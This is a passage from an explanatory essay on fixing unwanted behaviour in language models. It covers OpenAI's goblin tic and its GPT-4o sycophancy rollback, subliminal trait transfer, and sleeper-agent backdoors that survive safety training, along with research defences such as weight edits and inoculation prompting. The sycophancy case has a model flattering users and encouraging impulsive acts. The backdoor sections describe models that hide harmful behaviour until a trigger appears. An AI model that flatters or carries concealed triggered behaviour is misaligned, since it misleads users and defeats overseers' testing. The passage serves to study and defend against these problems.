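Skianis and Likas conclude that this kind of editing "adds legibility, not accuracy". They could identify the working part of many edits by reading the changed weights, and in 37 of 47 such edits, that part alone kept at least 90% of the accuracy. Nobody could expect this from a model whose 494 million weights have all moved slightly. The small edits were also safer, as none of the 44 that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, while 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did. But these results concern adding simple skills, not removing bad conduct.

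### Goblins and flattery in released models

Developers rarely explain in detail how they corrected a released model. One exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), about its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company was not alarmed until GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often.

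The first clue was that the word appeared mostly in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so on average a Nerdy response mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI then compared pairs of outputs from reinforcement learning, with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to the versions with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

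That reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers without it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. Rewarded answers containing goblins entered the fine-tuning data, which made later answers more likely to contain them.

The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. Filtering took some judgment, because raccoons, trolls and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

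However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI addressed the habit in Codex, its coding tool, by adding an instruction to the prompt. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who want the goblin mentions, so the habit evidently remained in the weights. A weight edit might have been a reasonable stopgap because the habit is narrow and easy to count, but OpenAI does not mention trying one. It also gives no figures for any model trained after the fix.

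In an earlier and more serious case, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new signals together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

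OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the model's sycophancy, which no test before launch measured specifically. Offline tests looked good and users in a trial liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Three days after completing the rollout, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It had changed the system prompt the night before to limit the harm.

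Restoring old weights is fast and predictable but crude, since it also discards whatever the update improved. OpenAI's first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to the training itself. In both cases, the company traced the fault to its training signals but used a prompt or an older model to fix the problem for users.

### Traits hidden in clean data

The goblins were visible in the training data, but a model can also pass on a trait through data that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything besides numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the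 rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes favours cats too.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it depended on the size of the LoRA add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

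Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, that the effect is weak in many settings but not limited to LoRA. They produced it by training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and also transferred preferences between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among these was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and a model of another design, 14% of students did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

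Part of the signal is how often the teacher chooses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference. The OLMo models acquired only 5–36%, so most of the signal there must come from something else.

A content filter has nothing to remove from such data, and rewriting the data is unreliable. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in many settings, students still acquired the trait after the researchers paraphrased the prompts.

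Here a weight edit may do what a data filter can't. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, remove the trait from the student without knowing in advance what it is. They have one teacher generate datasets for several unrelated tasks, fine-tune the same base model on each, and record the changes in its weights. A teacher's hidden preference should alter the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes needed for the tasks should vary. With Δ̄ as the average change and S as the matrix of how the changes vary and covary, the estimated direction of the trait is

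u = S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1

Suppose the average change is 1 along the trait and 10 along a useful skill, with variances of 0.04 and 25 respectively. Dividing each average by its variance gives 25 and 0.4, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait, even though the skill accounts for most of the change. ROME similarly uses C⁻¹ to turn its detector away from common keys.

To find out what the trait is, Egan and colleagues exaggerate the change along u until the model mentions the animal in answers to unrelated questions. They then remove just enough of that component for the preference to disappear. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this suppressed the preferences with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

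However, the calculation produces a direction whether or not there is a hidden trait, so a person still has to judge what that direction does. The calculation would also fail for a trait that helps with the tasks. A liking for owls doesn't help a model continue a list of numbers, but a tendency to cut corners could be harder to separate from skill at programming.

### Behaviour that waits for a cue

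Training on good examples can correct only the behaviour that appears during training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave harmfully only under a particular condition, called the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes how the behaviour survived reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it. This is probably because a model that never encounters its trigger during safety training already gives good answers, so training has little to correct.

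Those models had their backdoors planted on purpose, but the experiments with insecure code and fish recipes show that something similar can arise by accident when a distinctive part of the data is bad. The cue can be an ordinary topic such as the sea instead of an odd code word, and a developer who doesn't know about the bad examples has no particular reason to test questions on that topic.

Inoculation prompting can limit the damage by changing how the bad examples are presented. During training, the developer adds a system prompt that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, then removes the prompt afterwards. This resembles preventative steering, but uses a sentence instead of a vector. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on 90 innocuous answers that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 used an unusual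 answer format, and without inoculation, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers in that format.

The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of them when there was no system prompt. When the researchers put the instruction back, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, apparently because it shares words with the original instruction.

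Inoculation works better when the model itself wrote the bad answers it is trained on, which is closer to how developers use inoculation in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the original instruction, 11.6% of its responses were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. When it had learned from its own answers, instructions similar or opposite to the original no longer caused any misalignment.

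In one of the OpenWSP tasks, language models have since removed a planted backdoor by editing weights, but they were told that there was one to remove. A developer whose model has learned a conditional behaviour from a few bad examples would first have to suspect that the behaviour exists.
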